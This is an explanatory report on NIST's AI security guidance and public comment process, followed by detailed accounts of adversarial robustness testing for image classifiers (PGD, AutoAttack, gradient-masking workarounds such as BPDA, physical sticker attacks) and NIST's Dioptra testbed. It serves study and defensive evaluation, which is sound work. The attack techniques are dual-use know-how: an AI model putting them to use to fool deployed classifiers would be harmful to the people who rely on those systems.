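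In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepted the focus on misuse. It noted that future guidance would have to deal with accidents and with misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. A footnote in the January draft explicitly excludes accidental harms, but this does not amount to a refusal, because MIRI had asked for future guidance.

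In its response to the July draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended reorganising the whole document by arranging the objectives according to stages in a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. US AISI kept the seven objectives in their old order and added a diagram showing which stages each one belongs to.

A change that matches a commenter's request does not prove that the comment caused it. NIST thanked the commenters as a group and did not link any change to a particular submission. Staff may have decided on some changes themselves, and they were finishing the text in the last weeks of the administration that had ordered it.

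### A draft without a final version

The second round of comments ran until 15 March 2025, although President Trump had revoked the order behind the guidance in January. The day before the deadline, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which included material from four IST reports, one of them not yet published.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still refers to "Draft NIST AI 800-1". The centre has meanwhile turned to narrower subjects, including automated benchmark tests in AI 800-2. NIST's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift covers the uplift study, one kind of test from the evaluation appendix.

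### The Cyber AI Profile

The second project is based on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary NIST document that lists the results a good security programme should achieve. The framework groups these results into broad functions, then categories, then subcategories. A community profile adapts the list to a particular sector or technology. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8596, or the Cyber AI Profile) adapts it to AI.

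It has three focus areas:

- "Secure" covers the protection of AI systems that an organisation uses. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of AI that balances loads on a power grid. Poisoning and prompt injection are mainly problems for this area.
- "Defend" covers the use of AI to improve an organisation's own cyber defences.
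- "Thwart" covers protection against attackers who use AI, and so applies even to an organisation that has no AI systems.

NIST asked for comments much earlier than it did with AI 800-1. It published a concept paper in February 2025, and NIST's *Share Your Thoughts* invited responses by 14 March and announced a workshop for 3 April. Online meetings followed in the summer. When the preliminary draft came out in December, more than 6,500 people had joined the project's mailing list and discussion group, according to D2P Magazine. The comment period lasted until 30 January 2026, with a second workshop midway through.

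Some businesses had an interest in limiting new guidance. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST at the concept stage that advances in AI did not necessarily require fundamental changes to cybersecurity, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros*. Lawyers also had reason to watch the wording because the voluntary Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue companies after a breach, as Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warned.

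NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which the agency circulated before an online session in April, describes its proposed responses to two of the main complaints. The first was that the priority ranks were unclear. For each focus area, the preliminary draft ranked every subcategory 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Commenters asked for better names and definitions, another level, and an explanation of the method and of why the same subcategory could rank differently in different areas.

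NIST considered refining the three levels, adding a fourth, or replacing them with a measure of how far AI changes ordinary practice. It preferred to remove the ranks. It argued that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that the ranks could conflict with those in other profiles, and that they would soon be out of date. A manager might also struggle to get money for something essential that the Profile had ranked lowest. These are sensible reasons, but the main requests in NIST's summary were for clearer ranks, not for their removal. Without ranks, a small organisation that cannot do everything at once would lose some advice about where to start.

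The second complaint was about the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST had used it wherever it found nothing specific to AI. For example, encrypting a model's stored parameters is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Commenters said that "standard" means different things in different industries, and that the phrase could hide differences such as attacks through prompts. NIST proposed to replace the phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified."

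NIST also had to define the new phrase. One option would have reminded organisations to safeguard a model's connections with other systems and the channels through which it acts. NIST instead chose a definition under which the existing security programme is sufficient. The choice matters for an assistant that can send email, because an attacker who hijacks it would do damage through those channels. A reader who sees the phrase beside a subcategory could conclude that nothing more is necessary.

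These were proposals for discussion, and the next draft will show whether NIST kept to them. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's Security Engineering and Risk Management Group, expected that draft "sometime this summer". NIST has not yet released an initial public draft, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, reworded after the renaming order of 29 September, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

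### The control overlays

The Profile describes results and leaves organisations to decide how to achieve them. People at its first workshop wanted something more practical, and NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* attributes a second project, the control overlays, to their feedback. Federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them to it. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

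Comments helped start this project, but it has fallen behind schedule. In 2025, NIST aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. By then, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) had set new targets of April to June for the first two volumes and 2027 for the final version of the whole series. Washington Technology reported in May that the predictive AI draft would arrive in the summer and the one on agents by early autumn. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October, the January outline was still the newest text on its page.

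The planned release order also fits poorly with what participants at the January 2026 workshop asked for. They told NIST that agents might need special treatment in all three of the Profile's focus areas and that the Profile should include more examples of agents, but the outline's release plan puts the volume on agents last.

### Zero drafts

NIST has also tried to bring public comment into formal standards, where taking part is usually harder. A person who wants to influence an ISO/IEC standard normally has to join a national committee and attend its meetings for years. Under a pilot project that began in 2025, NIST collects public views on a subject, such as how to document or test AI systems, and writes a "zero draft". It then offers the draft to a standards body as a starting point.

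Commenting on a zero draft lets outsiders easily influence the first version, but the standards body's members can still rewrite or reject the text under their own rules. A group that comments but lacks the resources to follow the negotiations may later find that its contribution has been removed.

### Influence and delay

Public comment improved parts of this guidance, or at least coincided with improvements. The evaluation appendix in AI 800-1 makes it much easier to judge what a test result means, and commenters pointed out a phrase in the Profile that could have misled readers about attacks on language models. A common objection is that well-resourced organisations dominate the process. Writing a detailed response to a technical draft in 45 days takes specialist staff, and some organisations do it repeatedly. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams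 and colleagues say that their non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already sent NIST two other submissions that year.

The changes to AI 800-1 partly support the objection, since some favoured SIIA and the AI Alliance but none favoured EPIC. But these are a few submissions out of more than 70, and resources do not determine what a group wants. MIRI and SIIA both have specialist staff and asked for quite different things. Companies that build models also know which tests are practical, so it would be odd for NIST to ignore them. Comparing every submission with every change would be a stronger test. The number of participants cannot replace that comparison, because thousands of people followed the Profile and NIST still preferred an answer on priorities that was not among the main requests.

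The other objection, that drafts become outdated before they are final, has stronger evidence behind it. AI 800-1 has been a draft for more than two years. Its examples of tests include MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions that leading models have since largely mastered. Pillitteri conceded to Washington Technology that NIST's standards cannot keep pace with AI. Her answer was to release each document quickly as a draft, because organisations are already adopting AI, and to revise it as NIST learns more.

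That approach suits advice that should stay useful for years, such as how to equip a red team. It works less well for details that may not survive the next round. A company that built its security plan around the Profile's three priority levels in December 2025 learned four months later that NIST wanted to delete them. Participants at the January workshop asked NIST to avoid overly specific content so that the Profile would last, but they also asked for use cases, worked examples and help with testing, which are the parts most likely to become outdated.

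## Measuring image classifiers with AutoAttack and RobustBench

NIST tells developers to test their models but lets them choose the test. Researchers who study image classifiers have largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four evasion attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes testing new defences this way as "an unwritten rule".

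### The perturbation budget

A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Its loss is a number that is low when the correct class is well ahead and high when a wrong class is. An attacker who wants a wrong answer therefore searches for the altered picture x′ with the highest loss:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the threat model allows. Without a budget, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct label. Researchers choose ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*.

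The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, say that researchers mostly use norms because it is hard to define a measure of what people can see. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, on a scale from 0 to 1. RobustBench uses two norms:

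- The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so the attacker can move every value up or down by as much as eight levels, about 3% of the range.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the usual budget is 0.5. An attacker who spreads this evenly can move each value by only about 2.3 levels. They could instead spend it all on one value and move that by half the range.

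### An exact answer for a linear model

For a simple enough model, the worst change can be worked out by hand. Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each value in the picture, and b is a constant. It answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. Changing the value xᵢ by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible under an L∞ budget, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. The score then falls by

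ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other change within the budget can do more, because every term is already at its worst.

If a picture's score is 0.4 and the absolute values of the weights sum to 10, an attack with ε = 0.03 can lower the score by at most 0.3, to 0.1, so the answer does not change. With ε = 0.05, the score can fall by 0.5, to −0.1, which changes the answer. The threshold is ε = 0.4 / 10 = 0.04, and no attack with a smaller ε can succeed.

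The example also shows why random noise is a poor test. Suppose the sum of 10 comes from 1,000 weights, each 0.01 in size. If a tester moves every value up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically changes by about 0.016. The attacker also moves each value by 0.05, but changes the score by 0.5, about 30 times as much.

### One step or many

A neural network isn't linear, and its worst case is hard to find. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Attackers instead use the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each value in the picture and so serves the same purpose as the weights in the linear example.

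The simplest method takes one step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, give the formula for this "fast gradient sign method":

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A single-step attack changes every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the exact worst case for a linear model, but in a neural network the slope of the loss changes over the step, so the attack can miss the worst case. The attack takes little compute, but its success rate is low, especially against a defender who expects it.

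Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps 40 times.

A classifier's measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a classifier trained only on one-step attacks with a budget of 12/255. Its accuracy was 80.23% on clean images and zero under AutoAttack. PGD is much stronger than a one-step attack but can still miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. Another classifier in the same paper had an accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Testing it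 with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 8.8 percentage points.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Some defences hide the gradient without removing the model's mistakes, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow. But an attacker can find images that fool a similar model without the rounding, and Kurakin and colleagues explain that these images will often fool the defended model too.

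Early tests didn't always catch this. In 2017 Google Brain, a research group, ran a competition in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers tested them against each other on 5,000 secret pictures. This was fairer than letting the inventors of a defence attack it themselves. The winning defence cleaned noise from each picture before classifying it. It worked against attackers who couldn't see the defence, but Kurakin and colleagues warn that defences of this kind fail against a white-box attacker who knows about them.

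In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner sorted the problem into three types, each with an attack to match. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* lists them:

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step when classifying the picture but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The name of this technique is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
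- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable to avoid the chain.

These attacks are now standard, but defences that need them for a proper test keep appearing. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses and rebuilds each picture. The classifier scored 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under white-box PGD, so the attack appeared to have no effect. Black-box PGD lowered the score to 48.76%, and an adaptive attack using BPDA lowered it to 0.98%. The black-box result showed that the white-box result was misleading, since an attacker who knows more about the model should do at least as well as one who knows less.

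Masking can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers that read marks on ballot papers became so confident that the computer's arithmetic rounded their outputs to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradients zero. The researchers avoided this problem by using a modified version of a loss function from AutoAttack.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many bad evaluations on two features of PGD. Somebody has to choose the step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. The usual loss, cross-entropy, also flattens out when a model is very confident. AutoAttack addresses both problems and adds two attacks that work differently. It runs the four in order, and each one tries only the pictures that the previous ones failed to break:

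1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best picture so far. It takes 100 steps.
2. **Targeted APGD** uses the same search with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
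3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the highest loss within the budget.
4. **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. Because it uses no gradients, masking them does not stop it.

If the correct class has the highest score, z₁, and the next two scores are z₂ and z₃, the untargeted DLR loss is −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃). For scores of 5, 3 and 1, that is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but it wouldn't change the DLR loss or any of the classifier's answers. On one defended model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.67%, and APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%.

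Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. The measured robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than ten points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. One CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, but only 26.93% when tested with AutoAttack.

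None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. APGD with cross-entropy left one model with 89.48% accuracy, and two of the other attacks reduced it to zero. On models that don't mask their gradients, the later attacks may add nothing, as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found for its own classifiers. They are still worth running, because a tester can't be sure in advance whether a model masks its gradients.

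The settings are the same for every model, so differences in scores don't come from one tester trying harder or choosing a better step size. This only holds if people run the whole test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models, which is often more than the gap between neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

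However, because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack cannot adapt to a new defence, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until it passes. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench deals with this weakness partly by restricting which classifiers can enter. Croce and colleagues exclude three types because standard attacks are unreliable against them: classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The ban on random components excludes randomised smoothing, one of the three defences that NIST considers promising, so the leaderboard doesn't cover every serious approach.

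A new entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers accept some entries temporarily without the model but mark them as unverified. The software also gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, since that suggests masking. The rule came from testing a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one lowered that to 7.40%.

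Anyone can submit a stronger attack result against a listed model. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained, and it ranks models by the lowest.

### The best results so far

In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ attacks at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June. AutoAttack's leaderboard, which grew into RobustBench, began with the results from 2020.

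| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Early PGD-trained model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in AutoAttack's first results (2020) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best in March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best in 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best in 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy has risen by about 14 percentage points since the first leaderboard, and clean accuracy by four. About half of the gain in robust accuracy came in the first year. The basic method, training on adversarial examples, has hardly changed, but the leading models use more data. The top model used 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Under attack, the top model still misclassifies about 26 of every 100 images, including six that it would misclassify without an attack.

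The leaderboard may not include the best model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench did not list their model in April 2026, so it had not gone through the organisers' checks or attracted adaptive attacks there.

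The second-placed entry shows why those checks matter. Its developers added a processing step called MeanSparse to the top model. Under AutoAttack, this appears to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but under an adaptive attack with BPDA, robust accuracy is 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse.

The table also understates how much clean accuracy defended models lose. The top model's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the undefended classifier, but that classifier is far from the best available. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from this leaderboard with the best undefended one, which scores 99.50%, and found an average gap of 12 points. The average gap was 7.6 points when Bunzel compared them with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The second figure is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence itself,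 although Bunzel had to use a similar design for more than half of the models because no figure for the exact one was available. Bunzel also accepts MeanSparse's 75.28% as reported, which slightly overstates the robustness gained.

### Testing the attacks

All these figures depend on the quality of the attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) examine how far people can trust them. They draw on *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. The implementations come from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. The benchmark tests them on five models for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

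AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both classifications and gradient computations. Earlier comparisons often limited the number of steps instead, which favoured attacks that do more work in each step. AttackBench also keeps the best altered image found during the search, whereas many libraries return the last one.

The benchmark then scores each attack across a range of budgets instead of at a single ε. As the budget grows, robust accuracy falls, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, and A* the area under the curve that results from taking the best attack for each picture. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the combined attacks break every picture, then

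optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

For instance, with ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1, A = 0.036 and A* = 0.03, the optimality is 0.054 / 0.06, or 90%. A score of 100% would mean that an attack did as well as all the others combined, but not necessarily that it found the true worst case, which nobody knows.

Under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the attacks differed widely in both reliability and cost:

| Attack | Optimality | Runtime (seconds) |
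|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 97.6% | 626 |
| APGD | 97.5% | 712 |
| PDPGD, another gradient-based attack | 90.8% | 285 |
| APGD, as implemented in the ART library | 77.5% | 390 |
| One-step gradient method | 62.9% | 8 |
| DeepFool, as implemented in the Foolbox library | 46.8% | 64 |

The top two attacks are the searches that AutoAttack uses, which supports RobustBench's reliance on it. PDPGD takes less than half the time but scores about seven points lower. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which is a good reason to combine several, as AutoAttack does.

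The fourth row shows how much an implementation can matter. The gap is even larger under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes: APGD scores 90.9% in its original version and 26% in ART's. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of starting the search from five random points instead of one, which uses up the available passes before the attack can try smaller budgets. This default isn't really a bug, since the extra starts would probably help with a fixed ε and no limit on passes.

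On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy. The 2025 paper calls both versions optimal or nearly so, which is true of the CIFAR-10 results but not the ImageNet ones. Testers therefore can't assume that the original code is the safe choice.

The benchmark also found programming errors. One attack crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every picture, and another fails on certain labels. A simple check can catch some of these problems. An attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture should succeed every time, because it could replace the picture entirely. One implementation succeeded on only 42.9% of pictures. A defence tested with it would get a high robust accuracy because the attack was faulty.

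### Attackers who do something else

A common objection to RobustBench is that hardly any real attacker adjusts an image's 3,072 numbers by up to eight levels each. Someone who puts tape on a road sign, for example, doesn't make changes of this kind. Most attackers can't see inside the model or control its exact input, and many don't care whether a person would notice the change. The makers of the phishing pages in NIST's taxonomy, for instance, used simple tricks such as cropping.

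Some attackers do control every pixel. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters an image file to get past a filter, then uploads it to a social network. Croce and colleagues argue more generally that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. This seems right, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes isn't secure. RobustBench adds that models trained to resist small changes have proved useful for other purposes, such as adapting to new tasks, which is a good reason to study them but has little to do with security.

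The white-box assumption is also cautious. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested attacks on defended ImageNet models without access to the models' internals. Even adaptive attacks succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against the strongest of these models.

The evidence suggests that robustness to one type of change carries over poorly to others. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) let the attacker change only 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, but by any amount. A model that RobustBench lists with 56.14% robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to 7.4%, while another model, trained against attacks on a few pixels, kept 31.9%. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

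Physical attacks differ even more. A camera records an object from changing angles and distances and in changing light, so the attacker has less control over the exact pixels and needs a change that works under all these conditions. The usual solution is a patch or sticker, which covers a small area but can look like anything. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier identified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the frames. This shows that an attack can still work when the image comes from a camera, but not how a commercial car would have behaved, because the researchers had trained the classifier themselves.

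Croce and colleagues named patches as a candidate for a future leaderboard, but in July 2026 the adversarial leaderboards available to Bunzel still covered only the L∞ and L2 norms. The top model's score of 73.71% therefore doesn't indicate how often a patch, such as a sticker, would fool it.

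## Dioptra, NIST's software for testing models under attack

Dioptra is NIST's free software for organising experiments that test models under attack. Users decide what to test, and the software runs their code and records what they did, without ranking the models. RobustBench compares classifiers using the same pictures, attacks and perturbation budget, so someone who wants to test a speech recogniser, or a road-sign classifier against stickers, has to build their own experiment and can use Dioptra to organise it.

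### Too many combinations

To test a defence, a tester has to choose an attack, a model and a dataset, and the result may change with each choice. *Motivation*, a page of NIST's Dioptra manual, calls this a "combinatorial explosion". For example, ten attacks, eight defences, five models and four datasets make 1,600 combinations, even if the strength of each attack is fixed. A paper that tests three attacks against three defences, on one model and two datasets, covers 18 of them. If the next paper covers a different 18, readers can't tell whether its defence is better or just had easier tests.

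Results can also be hard to repeat. A paper may leave out the attack's step size or the exact version of the code, so another laboratory has to guess them.

Dioptra makes each combination of attack, defence, model and dataset less work to test, though it doesn't reduce the number of combinations. A user can swap one attack for another without changing the rest of the experiment. NIST hopes this will make it easier to see whether a defence that stops one attack also stops others, and whether it still works on a different model or dataset.

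### How a test runs

Dioptra runs Python code that its users write or import. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* sets out five steps:

1. Write the functions, which Dioptra calls tasks. One task might load pictures, and another might train a model or alter pictures to fool it.
2. Register the tasks in a plugin, a package that other experiments can reuse.
3. Define an entry point, a workflow that puts the tasks in order and lists the settings that a user can change.
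4. Create an experiment, which groups entry points with the runs that people make from them.
5. Run a job, which is a single run of an entry point with particular settings.

The entry point holds most of the experiment's logic. It defines which tasks use the output of which others, and Dioptra works out the running order from that. Every input and output has a declared type. As NIST's *Entrypoints* explains, this lets the software reject a faulty workflow before it starts, such as one that passes text to a task that needs a table of data. The check covers only types, so a workflow that tests the wrong model can still pass.

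When a user submits a job, Dioptra puts it in a queue, and a worker takes it from there and runs it. Each worker is a container, a software package that includes all the libraries the code needs. Dioptra comes with two workers, for the machine learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, and users can build others. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, the system can run on a laptop or across several machines, but a laptop severely limits the computation. SC Media reported in 2024 that the official test machine was an Nvidia server with four graphics processors.

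A job can save its outputs, such as a trained model or a set of altered pictures, as "artifacts" that later jobs can load. Dioptra also takes snapshots, which NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines as specific versions of a plugin, entry point, experiment or other resource. If someone edits an attack in March, a colleague can still retrieve the version that produced February's result.

Repeating a run exactly also requires the same random choices, so a careful user would make the random seed, the number that determines those choices, one of the job's settings. Even then, some calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run.

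### From the first testbed to version 1.1.0

Dioptra began as a security project, which Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) presented in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* as a testbed for evaluating attacks and defences. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, showed it to a federal advisory board on information security and privacy in July 2022. It was then an alpha version, an early release for users willing to work with unfinished software.

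Version 1.0.0, from July 2024, added a web interface, user logins and the tracking that lets people repeat a run. MITRE did much of the work. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, the official record of that version, credits 15 people, of whom 11 worked at MITRE and four at NIST.

As of May 2026, the newest release was version 1.1.0, dated 19 February in *recent updates for dioptra-platform* (2026), a feed from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. NIST's description of version 1.1.0, in *Dioptra*, is almost the same as its 2024 description, so it is hard to tell from them what changed in the software. The clearest difference is that the stated purpose changed from tracking AI "risks" to tracking "potential benefits and negative consequences".

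Both descriptions also list access controls as "coming soon". For now, all users belong to one public group. NIST suggests using Dioptra to give a red team controlled access to a model, but an organisation that wants to hide the details of a defence from its red team would probably need a separate installation.

### A worked example

In NIST's outline of an adversarial experiment, one workflow trains a model and another creates attacked inputs. The example below follows that outline and adds a defence. Its numbers are invented.

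Suppose a company wants to test a road-sign classifier on 1,000 photographs. The company's threat model is a white-box attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

The tester first runs the training workflow, which loads the training pictures, trains a classifier, measures its accuracy on the test photographs and saves the classifier. The attack workflow then takes the saved classifier, the budget, the step size and the number of steps as inputs. It runs PGD on every test photograph, saves the altered versions and measures accuracy again, which falls from 96% to 12%.

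The tester chooses adversarial training as the defence. They write a task that adds attacked pictures to the training data, put it into a copy of the training workflow and run the copy. The new classifier has a clean accuracy of 89%.

For the last measurement, the tester has to run the attack workflow again with the new classifier as its input. It would be easy to reuse the stored photographs from the first attack instead, but PGD altered those to fool the old classifier. The new classifier gets 81% of them right, compared with 54% of the photographs altered to fool it.

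| Job | Classifier | Photographs | Accuracy (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undefended | Original | 96% |
| 2 | Undefended | Altered to fool the undefended classifier | 12% |
| 3 | Defended | Original | 89% |
| 4 | Defended | Altered to fool the undefended classifier | 81% |
| 5 | Defended | Altered to fool the defended classifier | 54% |

The defence raises robust accuracy by 42 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by seven. A tester who stopped after job 4 would have reported a gain of 69 points. Dioptra would not flag job 4, because the job loads a valid model and a valid set of pictures. However, the stored record shows which pictures the job used, so an auditor could find the mistake there.

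### What the user has to supply

The company in the example chose its own threat model, attack and metric, and it still doesn't know whether 54% is good enough. In 2022, NIST advised users to start by identifying the specific threats they face and their assumptions about deployment, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NIST showcases platform for testing cybersecurity solutions for ML products*. Users should then choose relevant attacks, build the experiments, and develop metrics for their most serious risks. Booth told the advisory board that many measurements are available and that users need to understand how the ones they pick relate to their own deployment, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022).

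Dioptra does not define what a metric's value means. NIST's *Metrics* describes a metric as a name and a value, with an optional step number and time. Users choose the name, so two testers could both record an "attack success rate" calculated in different ways. A metric also has no field for a pass mark. A user can write a task that compares the result with a threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

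Dioptra can measure a fall in performance but can't certify a model, because a certificate would need an agreed threat model, attacks strong enough to test it properly and a minimum score, and NIST has not set any of these for Dioptra. The measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound. A tester who runs one weak attack will get a high score, even with a complete record of the test.

The news site OODA Loop reported in 2024 that NIST said developers could use Dioptra to learn how often, and in what circumstances, their system would fail. That claim needs the same qualification, since developers can learn this only for the attacks and conditions they try.

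NIST expects buyers and auditors, as well as developers, to use Dioptra. A buyer could specify the photographs, the attack settings and a minimum robust accuracy of 50% in a contract, then run the test on its own machines. The defended classifier above would pass, which would show that the supplier had met the contract, but not that the classifier would resist a sticker on a real sign.

### Language models and known uses

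Dioptra suits language models less well than image classifiers. In 2024 it worked only with models that users could download and run themselves, according to Digital Watch's *NIST unveils AI model risk test tool*. That excluded models available only through a company's own servers, which is how many leading developers offer theirs.

The current manual still uses attacks on predictive AI as its main example, and the experiments in its outline are on vision and audio models. In principle, a user could write a Python task that sends prompts to a language model on a company's servers. They would have to supply the prompts and find a way to judge the replies, which is harder than comparing a label with the correct answer. Attacks that need the model's gradients would not work, because the company normally doesn't reveal the gradients.

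NIST has used Dioptra on at least one kind of data besides images and audio. A timeline in webinar slides from NCCoE (2026), the NIST cybersecurity centre that developed the software, lists "testing with genomic models", which work with genetic data. The entry doesn't name the models or give results, so it is weak evidence of how useful the software is in practice. A published comparison by several laboratories running the same workflow would be much better evidence.

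More guidance may follow. NCCoE's project list, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives Dioptra's status as "Preparing Draft", and the centre plans to use "a test platform like Dioptra" to help produce practical advice on managing AI risks.

### Other test software

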